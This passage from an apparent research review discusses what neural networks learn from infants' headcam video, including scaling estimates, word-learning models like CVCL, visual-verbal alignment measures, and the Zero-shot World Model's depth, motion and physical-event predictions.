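The order of a child's experience may matter too. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues trained networks on headcam video from infants aged 2–4, 6–8 and 10–12 months, with about 40 hours from each age group. Networks trained on the youngest infants' video first and the oldest infants' last did best on later tests of recognising objects and actions. Networks trained on the same footage in reverse order did worst.

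Young infants can't move around much, and Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes their view as slow to change and often full of faces and ceilings. Sheybani and colleagues checked whether this simplicity was the cause. The gap between the two orders shrank considerably when they used still frames, or only frames with similar numbers of edges. It also shrank with longer training. So a good order seems to speed up learning, but there is less reason to think it changes what a network can eventually learn. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) creates a similar progression artificially, starting with grey, blurred pictures and moving to sharp, coloured ones. It reports that training this way before the standard method improved object recognition for networks that learned from infant headcam video.

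SAYCam recordings start at about 6 months of age and BabyView recordings at about 5, so networks trained on them miss the slow early months. Most of these networks also train on shuffled frames, which destroys the order of the video. *Memory Storyboard* (2025) instead trains on Sam's video as one continuous stream. Because neighbouring frames are so alike, it stores some past frames and mixes them in with the new ones.

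### How much video would be enough

Researchers who have trained networks on the same footage disagree about how well this works. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) calls self-supervised methods "highly effective" on children's video, while Long and colleagues describe vision models' improvement with more of it as "strikingly bad". They disagree mostly because they measure success differently. A network can do well on cats and chairs in Sam's house and still score far below an adult on ImageNet.

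Estimates of how far these models are from human-level accuracy vary enormously. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, trained networks on between 1.3 and 1,301 hours of video, mostly from headcams and films. He plotted their ImageNet accuracy against the logarithm of the hours and extended the line to human level. He set that level at 90% accuracy with five guesses allowed per image, based on two people who had studied 13 example pictures per category.

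Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, later repeated the exercise with masked autoencoders and up to 4,971 hours of video, only a tenth of it from SAYCam. This time he also varied the size of the network and the sharpness of the pictures, and fitted the formula

$$A=f_1(V)\,f_2(W)\,f_3(P),\qquad f_i(x)=a_i+b_i\log x$$

where $A$ is the accuracy, $V$ the amount of video, $W$ the number of weights in the network and $P$ the number of pixels per picture. The $a_i$ and $b_i$ are constants fitted to the results of 78 networks. Because the three terms are multiplied together, extra video is worth more to a large network with sharp pictures than to a small one with coarse pictures.

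Long and colleagues also used SAYCam and BabyView together to estimate how much continuous video, 24 hours a day, each method would need to match people on ImageNet. The table gives their estimates.

| Estimate | Training method | Share of ImageNet's labels used in the test | Video needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan, 2021 | Temporal classification | all | 4 years |
| Orhan, 2021 | Temporal classification | 1% | 900,000 years |
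| Orhan, 2021 | DINO | all | 1,000 years |
| Orhan, 2021 | DINO | 1% | 1.4 billion years |
| Orhan, 2023 | Masked autoencoder, larger network, sharper pictures | 2% | 2.3 years |
| Long and colleagues | DINOv2 | all | over 1,100 years |

With temporal classification, using the full set of labelled pictures instead of 13 per category cuts the estimate from 900,000 years to 4. This is another reason not to treat a linear-probe score as a measure of what the model learned from the video alone.

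The estimate of 2.3 years is the only one that combines few labels with a childlike amount of video. It is a much shorter extrapolation than the others, assuming only four times as much of everything as the largest experiment had. But that experiment reached 71% under the same test, so the remaining 20 or so points come from the formula. With 1% of the labels, the same projection gives 83.5%, which is below human level. If only the amount of video grows, while the network stays small and the image resolution low, Orhan's estimate is again 1 million to 100 million years.

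ImageNet is also an odd test of what a child would learn. It includes over a hundred breeds of dog, and Long and colleagues point out that toddlers can't sort all its categories either. A network that would need a thousand years of video to match adults on ImageNet could still have learned "dog" and "cup" about as well as a two-year-old. The studies didn't give children the same tests, so we can't tell from these curves.

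The BabyView results suggest that the training method limits the networks far more than the quality or amount of video. BabyView has sharper pictures than SAYCam, but training on similar amounts of each gave no better object recognition with BabyView. Adding another 424 hours of BabyView to the combined collection raised the nearest-neighbour score by one point and left the linear-probe score unchanged at 53.3%. Ego4D, with several times as much video from over 900 adults, reached only 54.4%. On the same 430 hours of BabyView, however, DINOv2 scored 52% with a linear probe, while an older method, MoCo v3, scored 27%. Any estimate of how much video a network needs therefore depends on the training methods available at the time, and a better method could lower it considerably.

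## Linking words to the things a child sees

A network trained only on video frames doesn't learn what things are called. The best-known network that also learns names is the Child's View for Contrastive Learning model (CVCL), which Vong and colleagues trained on Sam's 61 hours of video. The recordings supplied 37,500 utterances paired with 600,000 frames.

### How the network learns from pairs

CVCL has a frame encoder and an utterance encoder. The frame encoder is an image network that was first trained on Sam's video without words. CVCL's training then changes only the last layer, which outputs an embedding of 512 numbers. The much simpler utterance encoder stores 512 numbers for each word and averages them over the utterance, so "the dog is chasing the cat" gets the same embedding as "the cat is chasing the dog".

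The word embeddings start out random. At each training step, the program takes a batch of $N$ frames, each with the utterance that someone spoke at that moment, and computes the similarity of every frame to every utterance. The contrastive loss is low when each frame is more similar to its own utterance than to the others:

$$L_{\text{frame}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

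Here $v_i$ is the embedding of frame $i$ and $u_i$ is the embedding of its utterance. If both have length 1, their dot product is their cosine similarity. A second term, $L_{\text{utterance}}$, has the same form but matches each utterance to its frame, and the full loss is the average of the two terms. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the network gives to the true pair. Suppose a batch has only two utterances, and a frame has a similarity of 0.3 to its own and 0.1 to the other. At a temperature of 0.07, the probability is

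$$\frac{e^{0.3/0.07}}{e^{0.3/0.07}+e^{0.1/0.07}}=\frac{72.6}{72.6+4.2}\approx 0.95$$

and the loss for this frame is only 0.06. If the two similarities were the other way round, the probability would be 0.05 and the loss 2.9, so the program would change the weights much more. At a temperature of 1, the first case would give a probability of just 0.55. Larger batches make the task harder. With seven false utterances at 0.1 instead of one, the true pair gets 0.71.

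A single pair of frame and utterance isn't enough for the network to link "bucket" to buckets. When someone asked Sam "You want to pour that in the bucket?", the frame might have shown sand, a spade, a hand and a bucket. But the sand and spade also appear with many utterances that don't contain "bucket", while buckets appear with "bucket" more often than chance would predict. Over many pairs, training moves the word's embedding closer to the embeddings of frames with buckets in them. Words such as "the" occur with everything, so their embeddings don't move consistently towards any particular kind of frame. Psychologists call learning from many pairs in this way cross-situational learning, and have proposed it as one way that infants learn words.

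The method assumes that an utterance from another moment does not describe a given frame, which is often false in a child's home. If Sam plays with sand on two days and his mother mentions sand both times, the loss pushes each frame away from the other day's description, even though it fits.

### What Sam's 61 hours were enough for

Vong and colleagues gave CVCL two forced-choice tests. One used frames from Sam's own video and covered 22 concepts that were common in both the video and the speech around him. The other used images of isolated objects and covered 64 concepts whose words appeared in CVCL's training data. The team also tested deliberately damaged versions of CVCL and two networks with much better training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with chance at 25%.

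| Network | 22 concepts, Sam's frames | 64 concepts, isolated objects |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| CVCL with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| CVCL with an untrained frame encoder | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP, trained on web images and captions | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Linear probe trained on labelled pictures | 81.6 | 90.7 |

The shuffled version had the same frames and sentences, but each sentence was paired with the wrong frame. Its score fell to chance, so CVCL must have learned words from what people said as each frame was recorded. The version with an untrained frame encoder shows how much the earlier visual learning contributed, although a few words with distinctive colours or textures, such as "sand", could be partly learned without it.

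On Sam's own frames, CVCL scored within five points of CLIP, and the two performed similarly on half of the concepts. But this test understates CLIP's advantage, because a typical frame has a floor, a hand and several toys, so "floor" may fit more than one of the four pictures. When each picture contained a single object, CLIP was nearly perfect, while CVCL scored above 50% on only 16 of the 64 concepts and a little above chance on another 42.

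One of CVCL's mistakes on familiar frames was connecting "hand" with sand, because people mostly said "hand" when Sam was playing with sand. A child who made this error would probably be corrected within a day. CVCL also did worse on concepts whose examples looked very different from one another, such as "toy", than on those whose examples looked much the same, such as "car" and "crib". Maps of the image regions that most affected its answers clearly highlighted balls and cars, but for "cat" and "paper" they sometimes highlighted a different part of the frame.

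A word can still refer to things that look different. Sam's home had wooden stairs indoors and blue ones outside, and the single embedding for "stairs" was close to frames of both. Older theories of concept learning often needed a special mechanism to divide a concept into subtypes like this, but in CVCL, contrastive training produced the division without one.

The team trained linear probes on smaller and smaller sets of labelled frames to find out how much harder it is to learn from natural speech than from labels. With 1% of the labels, the probe scored 65.9%, slightly better than CVCL. The team then compared the number of labelled frames with the number of times people had said the words, and estimated that one labelled example was worth at least seven natural ones. That difference is surprisingly small, and it suggests that 10 to 100 natural pairs are enough for many common words, at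 least in the home where the network learned them.

### Two more children and more hours

One boy's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* describes a replication with all three SAYCam children. Speech-recognition software transcribed the whole collection, producing 266,000 utterances, about seven times as many as before. The researchers, Vong and Lake, could not reliably separate the speakers, so they trained on all the transcribed speech, including the children's own.

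The researchers first repeated the original experiment with automatic transcripts of the same videos and a newer kind of frame encoder. The score on Sam's 22 concepts fell from 61.6% to 56.9%. They then trained the network only on other videos of Sam, so no test frame came from a recording used in training. It scored 57.1%, so CVCL's success doesn't depend on having nearly identical frames in training and testing. However, both sets of videos came from the same home and showed many of the same objects.

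Training on all of Sam's recordings, about 3.5 times as much material, raised the same design's score from 56.9% to 63.2%, which is less than two points above the original CVCL. The test may partly explain the small margin, since CLIP scores only 66.7% on it. Another hundred hours in the same rooms may also add little that is new.

To compare the children, Vong and Lake chose 41 concepts that all three had seen and heard about, such as "arm", "banana" and "porch". They tested each network on frames from its own child's videos. The best scores were about 51% for Sam, 49% for Asa and 43% for Alice, where chance was again 25%. After watching some of Alice's videos, the researchers suspected that her network did worse because her parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view. Utterance encoders that took account of word order and context made no consistent difference for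 any of the children.

The replication settles the doubt about Sam. It is weaker evidence that the three networks learned the same concepts, because nobody tested Alice's network on pictures from Sam's home. Each network could have linked "chair" only to the look of the chairs in one house and still have scored well. A test across homes would have been easy to add and much better evidence of convergence than three separate scores.

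### Concepts without names

CVCL's frame encoder may be able to distinguish more concepts than its vocabulary covers. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) searched the encoder for concepts that no one in the transcripts had named, such as "rug".

They used the web-trained CLIP to match words to neurons, the small units that make up an encoder. Each neuron responds more strongly to some pictures than to others. The team recorded each neuron's responses to a large set of pictures, used CLIP to score how well each of 30,427 words fitted each picture, and labelled each neuron with the word whose scores best matched its responses. To test "rug", they took the neuron that fitted the word best, ran four pictures through the encoder, and counted the picture that produced the strongest response in that neuron as the answer.

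With this method, CVCL scored 76.8% on objects outside its vocabulary and 79.5% on objects within it. When the researchers tested the same kind of object by name, using CVCL's own utterance encoder, it scored only 36.2%. Much of CVCL's weakness on isolated objects therefore seems to come from how it connects words to images, and less from how it represents the images.

However, the 76.8% score should be discounted somewhat. The method used CLIP to choose the neurons, partly by testing them on pictures from the collection that supplied the test, so some of the knowledge of what a rug is came from the web. It also found neurons for slightly under half of the 200 kinds of object, and the score leaves out the rest. An untrained version of the network had neurons matching about 28% of the kinds, so a match can easily occur by chance.

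A network trained on Sam's frames without speech scored 78.0% on the unnamed objects and 77.5% on the named ones, almost the same as CVCL. This is expected, because CVCL's frame encoder had done nearly all its learning before it received any words. It had already learned the categories, and the speech supplied names for some of them. This is more interesting for the natural abstractions hypothesis than if the network had needed a parent's speech to learn every distinction.

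Ke and colleagues also compared CVCL with web-trained networks layer by layer. The early layers, which respond to colours and textures, were quite similar. The last layers were very different, and CVCL's had far fewer neurons that respond to particular objects and scenes. Agreement on edges and colours is weak evidence of shared concepts, since almost any network that learns from pictures needs to detect them.

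### Speech that seldom matches the view

The most pessimistic results come from *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, May 2026), a study led from Meta. The team found that networks trained on BabyView learned almost no words. To find out why, they measured how well the words match the pictures in BabyView and three other collections, then compared BabyView with the other three.

Instead of counting the utterances above a fixed threshold, as Tan and colleagues had, Lin and colleagues measured how easy it is to tell real pairs from random ones. They used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity of each real pair, then shuffled the pairs and computed the similarities again. If $P$ is the distribution of scores for real pairs, $Q$ is the distribution for shuffled pairs and $M$ is the average of the two, the visual-verbal match is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

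$$\mathcal{A}=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

It is 0 if real and shuffled pairs have exactly the same scores, and 1 if their scores never overlap.

The other three collections were Ego4D, which is headcam video from adults; HowTo, a sample of instructional videos in which people describe what they are doing; and photographs with written captions. The team cut all four collections to similar sizes. Each had 400,000 to 480,000 picture-sentence pairs, about four million pictures for visual training, and 1.12 million words of text.

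Two kinds of network were trained on each collection. The contrastive network resembles CVCL but has stronger encoders, which continue training on their original tasks while the network learns to match pictures with sentences. The generative network learns to write the sentence that goes with a picture. None of the encoders were trained on any other data.

Existing tests for children contain few questions and often use words that a small training set lacks. Machine-DevBench, the team's own test, has over 3,700 questions and uses only words that occur in all four collections. It samples these words evenly by frequency, from those that occur once to those that occur more than 512 times. For each question, an image generator made two pictures in a photographic or cartoon style. For a noun, the wrong picture shows something of the same general kind, such as a cat for "dog". Other questions test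 adjectives, and eight sets test grammar with pairs such as a cup on the table and a cup under it. The overall score weights words and grammar equally, and random guessing would score about 50%.

| Training data | Visual-verbal match | Contrastive network, % correct | Generative network, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Ego4D | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| HowTo | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
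| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

On nouns alone, the contrastive network got 52.0% after training on BabyView and 77.5% after training on the photographs. The BabyView network's small advantage over chance came largely from questions about counting and comparison, which is odd given that it did so poorly on nouns. It may have learned a visual shortcut. Grammar is hard for contrastive networks in general. A large version of CLIP got 94.6% on nouns but only 70.4% on grammar.

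Photographs differ from headcam video in many ways besides their captions, so Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of the captions alone. They kept the same photographs and sentences but moved a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the captions to the wrong pictures. The contrastive network's score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, 64.6%, 61.2% and 48.8%, respectively. The generative network was more sensitive to the shuffling and scored close to chance with three quarters of the captions moved. The team concludes that the match between words and images causes the differences in performance.

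The experiment changed only the match, so it proves that match matters. But it also shows that the contrastive network can learn despite a great deal of mismatch, and I doubt that match explains the whole gap between photographs and headcam video. With three quarters of their captions shuffled, the photographs can have a match of at most about 0.14, the value the formula gives if real and random pairs never get the same score. HowTo has a better match, at 0.193, yet the network trained on it scored five points lower than the one trained on the shuffled photographs.

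The pictures probably account for part of the difference. On ImageNet, the encoder trained on photographs recognised 62% of pictures by their nearest neighbours, compared with 42% for the one trained on HowTo and 39% for the one trained on BabyView. The test pictures are also clean and centred, so they look more like photographs than a toddler's view.

BabyView's speech matches what the child sees less well than the captions match the photographs in any of the partly shuffled sets. By the same calculation, about 98% of the photographs' captions would have to be wrong for the match to be as poor as BabyView's. The figure falls to about 89% when a newer web-trained network is used to measure the match. The experiment tested no levels between 75% and 100%, so it missed the range most like a child's experience.

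Learning words did not improve the networks' visual recognition either. After contrastive training on BabyView, the frame encoder's nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet fell from 38.5% to 30.6%, and after generative training it fell to 18.1%. Some psychologists think that hearing names helps children form visual categories. If it does, these training methods do not reproduce that benefit.

### Better captions for the same footage

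Wang and colleagues tested the importance of the match between words and images more directly in BabyVLM-V2, by giving headcam frames accurate captions. Their network joins an image encoder to a language model with 1.1 billion weights, and both started untrained. It learned from the better-matched parts of SAYCam, which included 768,000 frame-utterance pairs, video clips and longer sequences.

The team then trained it further on about 113,000 practice questions made from SAYCam frames. The questions were meant to cover ten tasks adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of US psychological tests for children up to three and a half. This extra training makes it harder to attribute the result to learning from a child's experience, particularly because GPT-4o, which was trained on web data, helped label the pictures.

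The network did well on some of the tasks. It scored 96.4% on matching objects by their orientation, where chance was 33%, and it counted objects more accurately than GPT-4o. But it scored only 32.4% on the picture vocabulary test, which required choosing one of four pictures for a word. Adults scored 91.8%. The network's training had included 22,400 questions of exactly this type, with pictures cropped from SAYCam. On a simpler two-picture version, for which it had no training questions, it scored close to chance.

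Wang and colleagues then replaced the parents' speech with GPT-4o's descriptions of the same footage. The picture vocabulary score rose to only 34.3%, and the average over all tasks rose from 63.9% to 65.4%. If the poor match between speech and footage were the main obstacle, accurate descriptions should have helped far more.

This result is limited in two ways. The team had already discarded most of the badly matched speech, so there was less left to fix. Their network is also generative, a design that seems to learn nouns poorly even from good captions. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the generative network trained on captioned photographs scored 56.0% on nouns, against 77.5% for the contrastive one. Nobody seems to have trained a contrastive network on unfiltered headcam frames with accurate captions.

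### Why the scores seem to disagree

CVCL's 61.6% looks like a success and the BabyView network's 53.6% looks like a failure, but the tests are very different. The easiest difference to correct for is the number of options. Suppose a network knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is then $a=k+(1-k)c$, which gives

$$k=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

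This chance-corrected score is 0% for pure guessing and 100% for a perfect result, however many options there are.

| Network | Test | Options | Accuracy, % | Chance-corrected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 22 common concepts, Sam's home | 4 | 61.6 | 49 |
| Replication, Sam | 41 concepts, his own home | 4 | 51 | 35 |
| Replication, Asa | 41 concepts, his own home | 4 | 49 | 32 |
| Replication, Alice | 41 concepts, her own home | 4 | 43 | 24 |
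| CVCL | 64 isolated objects | 4 | 34.7 | 13 |
| BabyVLM-V2 | Picture vocabulary | 4 | 32.4 | 10 |
| BabyView, contrastive | Machine-DevBench | 2 | 53.6 | 7 |
| BabyView, generative | Machine-DevBench | 2 | 50.5 | 1 |
| Captioned photographs, contrastive | Machine-DevBench | 2 | 66.5 | 33 |

The gap between CVCL's two scores is larger than the gap between its lower score and the BabyView network's, so most of the disagreement comes from whether the test uses the child's own surroundings. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving CVCL and their contrastive BabyView network two older tests designed for children. With two pictures to choose from, CVCL got 59.2% and the BabyView network 57.0%. With four, they got 27.7% and 30.0%. Although CVCL is considered a success and the BabyView network a failure, they did about equally badly on the same unfamiliar pictures.

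Rare words are a smaller part of the explanation. The 22 concepts in CVCL's main test were among the most common in Sam's life, while Machine-DevBench includes many words that appeared only a few times in the networks' training data. But the networks trained on better-matched data led the BabyView network by more on common nouns than on rare ones. If rarity were the main problem, the BabyView network should have caught up on common nouns.

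The two tests also differ in their wrong answers, and correcting for chance doesn't adjust for this. CVCL's test drew them at random from the other concepts, so the alternatives to "ball" might be a kitchen, a cat and some stairs. Telling a dog from a cat, as in Machine-DevBench, requires a more exact idea of what the word covers.

For many words, CVCL seems to have learned what the thing looks like in Sam's house. Vong and colleagues show test pictures for four words, including "button" and "spoon". For at least two of the four, the network usually recognised one picture and never chose another. Its concepts partly match people's in extension, but they generalise poorly. Psychologists test infants with similar isolated pictures, and infants begin to connect words with things at 6 to 9 months. Ke and colleagues' results suggest that CVCL has much of what it would need to recognise such pictures,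 but it hasn't connected the right visual features to the words.

### What might close the gap

Lin and colleagues suggest several improvements, all still hypotheses. A network could learn which part of a picture goes with which part of a sentence. It could track what happens over time, since people often talk about what has just happened or is about to. It could also use social cues, such as where the speaker is looking or pointing, and learn from actions and their effects as well as from scenes. Finally, the training objective could be more robust to sentences unrelated to the view.

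The experiments that come closest to testing memory across time cover only a few seconds. Training CVCL with several nearby frames for each utterance, instead of one, raised its score from 59.3% to 61.6%. In *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025) replaced the frame encoder with one trained on two-second clips of Sam's video. This encoder recognised how an object was moving with 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for the best encoder trained on stills. But a word-learning network that used it scored 3.6 points below a similar network with a still-image encoder.

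This was hardly a fair test of video, because the team trained and tested the word-learning network on clips made of one still image repeated 16 times, with no movement to learn from. The words were also mostly nouns, and movement should matter more for verbs like "push" and "fall".

Word learning was a secondary question for Shi and colleagues. Their encoder was a masked autoencoder that filled in the edges of vision and the blind spots of the two eyes instead of random patches. This more lifelike masking made little difference to word learning and did not improve it, with a score 0.7 points lower than with random patches.

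Better-trained encoders do help. When Lin and colleagues trained a contrastive network on BabyView from scratch, it averaged 32.5% on the older tests for children, no better than the 37.5% expected from guessing. The average rose to 40.7% when they first trained the frame and sentence encoders separately, then continued that training while the network learned to match frames with sentences. The same change raised the average of the network trained on captioned photographs from 35.8% to 63.3%, so good encoders help far more when the sentences fit the pictures.

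These experiments did not test the role of social cues or action. The footage contains some social cues, since a caregiver's face and pointing hand are often in the frame. Lin and colleagues cite models from 2007 and 2009 that combined word statistics with social cues or a speaker's intentions. Action is harder to add because the network can't change what happens in a recording.

Lin and colleagues have made the problem an open competition. Entrants may train only on BabyView's first release, with no other pictures, text or sound, even to prepare the encoders, according to Meta's *EgoBabyVLM Challenge*. They should also repeat each training run from at least three random starting points, according to Meta's *What a submission is*, a sensible precaution because the baseline is only a few points above chance. The organisers will consider the challenge a success if an entry closes a meaningful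 part of the gap to web-trained networks without making the encoders worse at vision or language. Because the data stays the same, any large improvement would have to come from a better way of learning.

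## Depth, objects and physical events

For some abilities, a better way of learning from BabyView already exists. In April 2026, Aw and colleagues published the Zero-shot World Model, which learned from this footage to judge which of two points is farther away, separate objects from their surroundings and predict what happens when a hand pushes something. "Zero-shot" means nobody trained the network on these tasks or gave it solved examples.

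### Predicting a frame from a tenth of it

The network receives two frames from the same video, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart and each divided into 1,024 patches. It gets all of the first frame, $f_1$, but only 102 randomly chosen patches of the second, $f_2$, and has to fill in the rest. If $\Psi$ is the network and $m(f_2)$ is the second frame with most of its patches hidden, the prediction is

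$$\hat f_2=\Psi\big(f_1,\,m(f_2)\big)$$

and training reduces the average squared difference between $\hat f_2$ and $f_2$ over the hidden patches.

The first frame already shows the colours and textures of almost everything in view, so the network mainly lacks information about how the camera and the objects have moved. A few patches of the second frame supply most of it. When Aw and colleagues revealed ten patches, the error on the hidden patches was 65% lower than when they revealed none. When they revealed a tenth of the patches, it was 90% lower. The network therefore learns to treat a few patches as information about motion, and researchers can later give it patches that describe a motion that never happened.

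Unlike DINO, this method doesn't use recoloured, blurred or flipped copies of the frames.

### Seeing what moves together

After training, the team froze the network and extracted its knowledge without labels by making a small change to the input and comparing the new prediction with the old one.

The simplest readout measures how far a point has moved between two frames. The program paints a small white dot at position $x$ in the first frame and runs the network with and without it. The dot should reappear wherever that point is in the second frame, so the place where the two predictions differ most is the point's new position:

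$$\Delta=\Psi\big(f_1+\text{dot at }x,\;m(f_2)\big)-\Psi\big(f_1,\;m(f_2)\big),\qquad \text{motion}=\arg\max|\Delta|-x$$

If the dot was at (100, 120) and the difference is greatest at (112, 120), the point has moved 12 pixels to the right.

Finding an object builds on this. To outline a mug in a photograph of a table, the program does the following:

1. It uses the photograph as the first frame. The second frame is hidden except for one patch from the side of the mug, which the program has moved about 30 pixels to the right, and the corners of the picture, which stay where they were.
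2. The network fills in the rest. In the training videos, when part of a mug moved and the background didn't, the rest of the mug usually moved too. The network therefore predicts a picture with the whole mug shifted and the table in place.
3. The program uses the white dot to measure how far each point moved between the photograph and the prediction.
4. It keeps the points that moved more than a set distance, repeats the process for eight directions and combines the results into one outline.

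The corners indicate that the camera is still. Without them, the network could respond to the shifted patch as if the child's head had turned, and move the whole scene. Aw and colleagues argue that this hint is fair because animals can sense whether their own head is moving.

To estimate depth, the program uses two photographs taken at the same instant from slightly different positions, like the views from a person's two eyes. It treats them as the first and second frames and measures how far each point shifts between them, since nearer points shift more.

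### What 868 hours were enough for

The team trained two networks, one with 170 million weights and one with a billion, and compared them with other networks trained on BabyView and with systems trained on human-labelled answers. The motion score is the percentage of points placed correctly, averaged over five levels of strictness. The object score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. An outline that covered 80 of a mug's 100 pixels and 20 pixels of table would score 80/120, or 0.67.

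| System | Training data | Motion, % | Depth, % | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model, smaller | BabyView | 61.6 | 94.2 | 0.496 |
| Zero-shot World Model, larger | BabyView | 65.0 | 89.3 | 0.500 |
| Zero-shot World Model, larger | 7,000 hours of varied video | 74.0 | 96.1 | 0.610 |
| DINOv3 | BabyView | 34.9 | 72.8 | 0.484 |
| V-JEPA 2 | BabyView | 21.5 | 68.0 | 0.373 |
| Best system trained on labels | Labelled data | 62.5 | 100 | 0.622 |

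The motion result is the most impressive because the larger network beat systems trained specifically to measure motion between two frames. The depth test had only 103 pairs of photographs, so the smaller network's lead over the larger one amounts to five pairs. People scored 84.5% on the same questions, but they saw one photograph instead of two. On objects, the networks did about as well as one leading supervised system, which scored 0.506, but clearly worse than the best one.

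Aw and colleagues also trained the network on the 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between 9 and 30 months of age, and it learned the same abilities. It did about equally well when they showed it the video only once, in order of the child's age, shuffling clips only within periods of a day or less. This is closer to how a child receives experience, and neural networks often lose earlier learning when their data arrives in order.

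To test physical reasoning, the team made 100 before-and-after pairs of photographs of a hand acting on objects on a table, with 20 pairs for each of five principles. The principles were that an object moves as a whole, that an object falls when it loses its support, that moving the bottom of a stack moves the top, that pushing one object into another moves the second, and that moving one object does not move a separate one. The network received the "before" photograph, along with patches showing the hand's new position and an unmoved background. Its prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the "after" photograph than to the "before" photograph.

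The larger network scored 95% when the team compared pixels and 99% with a measure designed to match how similar pictures look to people. This scoring is lenient, because a prediction can be closer to the outcome while getting some of the movement wrong. When the team also checked whether the predicted motion was within 50% of the true motion, the network scored 98% or 99% for objects moving as a whole and for separate objects, but between 81% and 86% for the two kinds of support and for pushing.

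The network's deeper layers drew more on the hand patch than on the background when predicting the moved object. This is unsurprising when the hand patch is the main evidence of motion, and it doesn't show that the network represents the hand as belonging to someone with a goal. In a preliminary test on 12 scenes without hands, the network predicted that a heavy object would knock a light one away, but not the reverse.

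The benchmark leaves out object permanence, the expectation that a hidden object still exists. Aw and colleagues considered testing it but decided that such tests mainly measure memory, and their network has no memory beyond its two frames. Their results therefore cover events lasting less than half a second, mostly in plain view.

### The training rule and the readout

The network's success could come from how it learns or from how the researchers read information out of it. To separate the two, they trained otherwise identical networks with different parts of the frames hidden, and tested each with two readouts. One was their own method of changing the input, and the other was simple matching, which compares the embeddings of patches. Matching follows a point by finding the most similar patch in the second frame, and finds an object by grouping similar patches.

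| Hidden in training | Readout | Motion, % | Depth, % | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of second frame only | Changing the input | 61.6 | 94.2 | 0.496 |
| 90% of second frame only | Matching | 52.6 | 87.2 | 0.417 |
| 90% of both frames | Changing the input | 54.2 | 71.8 | 0.479 |
| 90% of both frames | Matching | 34.4 | 69.5 | 0.379 |
| 45% of both frames | Changing the input | 48.2 | 73.8 | 0.213 |
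| 45% of both frames | Matching | 12.7 | 54.3 | 0.163 |

The standard method gives the network one complete frame and a few patches of the next, which makes it learn which parts of the two frames correspond and improves both readouts. Hiding 45% of both frames leaves the same total number of patches visible, but the network does far worse. The matching scores for depth include 61 pairs of upside-down photographs, so they aren't exactly comparable with the other scores in that column.

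On objects, however, the standard network scored 0.417 with simple matching, worse than DINOv3's 0.484 on the same footage with the same kind of readout. DINOv3 reached 0.519 with sharper pictures. The Zero-shot World Model's small lead on objects in the earlier table therefore comes from its readout, but it leads on motion and depth with either readout.

### Order of learning and comparison with brains

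The smaller network learned depth much earlier in training than objects. Aw and colleagues measured how much of the training run it needed to make 80% of its eventual improvement on each task. Depth took 4.6% of the run, physical events 8.7%, motion 17.4% and objects at least 69.8%. The full run covers as much video as about 95 days of waking experience, so by this measure depth took about four days and objects more than two months.

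This order is only weakly comparable with a child's, because it depends on how difficult each test is and on the cut-off used. With a cut-off of 50% of the improvement, motion comes before physical events. The team presents the order as a prediction, and testing it would require giving children and networks matched tasks.

The team compared the network with brain recordings from people in scanners and from individual neurons in macaques, made while the people and macaques looked at photographs. They fitted a formula that predicts the brain's response to a photograph from the network's embeddings, then tested it on other photographs. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as the noise in the recordings allows. Early layers of the network best matched the areas that process vision first, and later layers matched later areas. The match with early areas also developed sooner in training.

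Training on BabyView instead of the usual data reduced the match with higher visual areas by 2.1% for the smaller network and 1.5% for the larger one. It reduced the match by 10.4% for V-JEPA 2, a network from Meta that learns by predicting embeddings of hidden parts of a video. Aw and colleagues take this as evidence that their method handles a child's data better.

When trained on BabyView, V-JEPA 2 lost more of its match to the brain than the smaller Zero-shot World Model, but it also started higher. Its average score fell from 1.07 to 0.96, while the Zero-shot World Model's fell from 0.99 to 0.97, leaving the two almost equal. Yet V-JEPA 2 scored only 37% on the physical events test, compared with at least 94% for the Zero-shot World Model. A network can therefore closely match brain responses to photographs and still predict poorly what objects will do. In all the networks compared,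 early layers match early visual areas, so that match is not evidence for the Zero-shot World Model's method in particular.

### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists usually test infants' physical knowledge with the violation-of-expectation method. They show an infant a possible event and a similar impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and has vanished when the screen lifts. If infants look longer at the impossible event, psychologists infer that the infants expected something else. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research suggesting that infants represent hidden objects by three and a half months and, by six months, notice when one solid object passes through another.

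For a network, the equivalent of looking time is prediction error. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on 472 hours of SAYCam. At each moment $t$, the network predicts the embeddings of the next few frames, $\hat z_t$, from the frames before them. Its surprise is the total absolute difference from the embeddings of what actually happens:

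$$S_t=\|\hat z_t-z_t\|_1$$

The program averages $S_t$ over the whole video. A pair of videos counts as correct if the impossible one has the higher average, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

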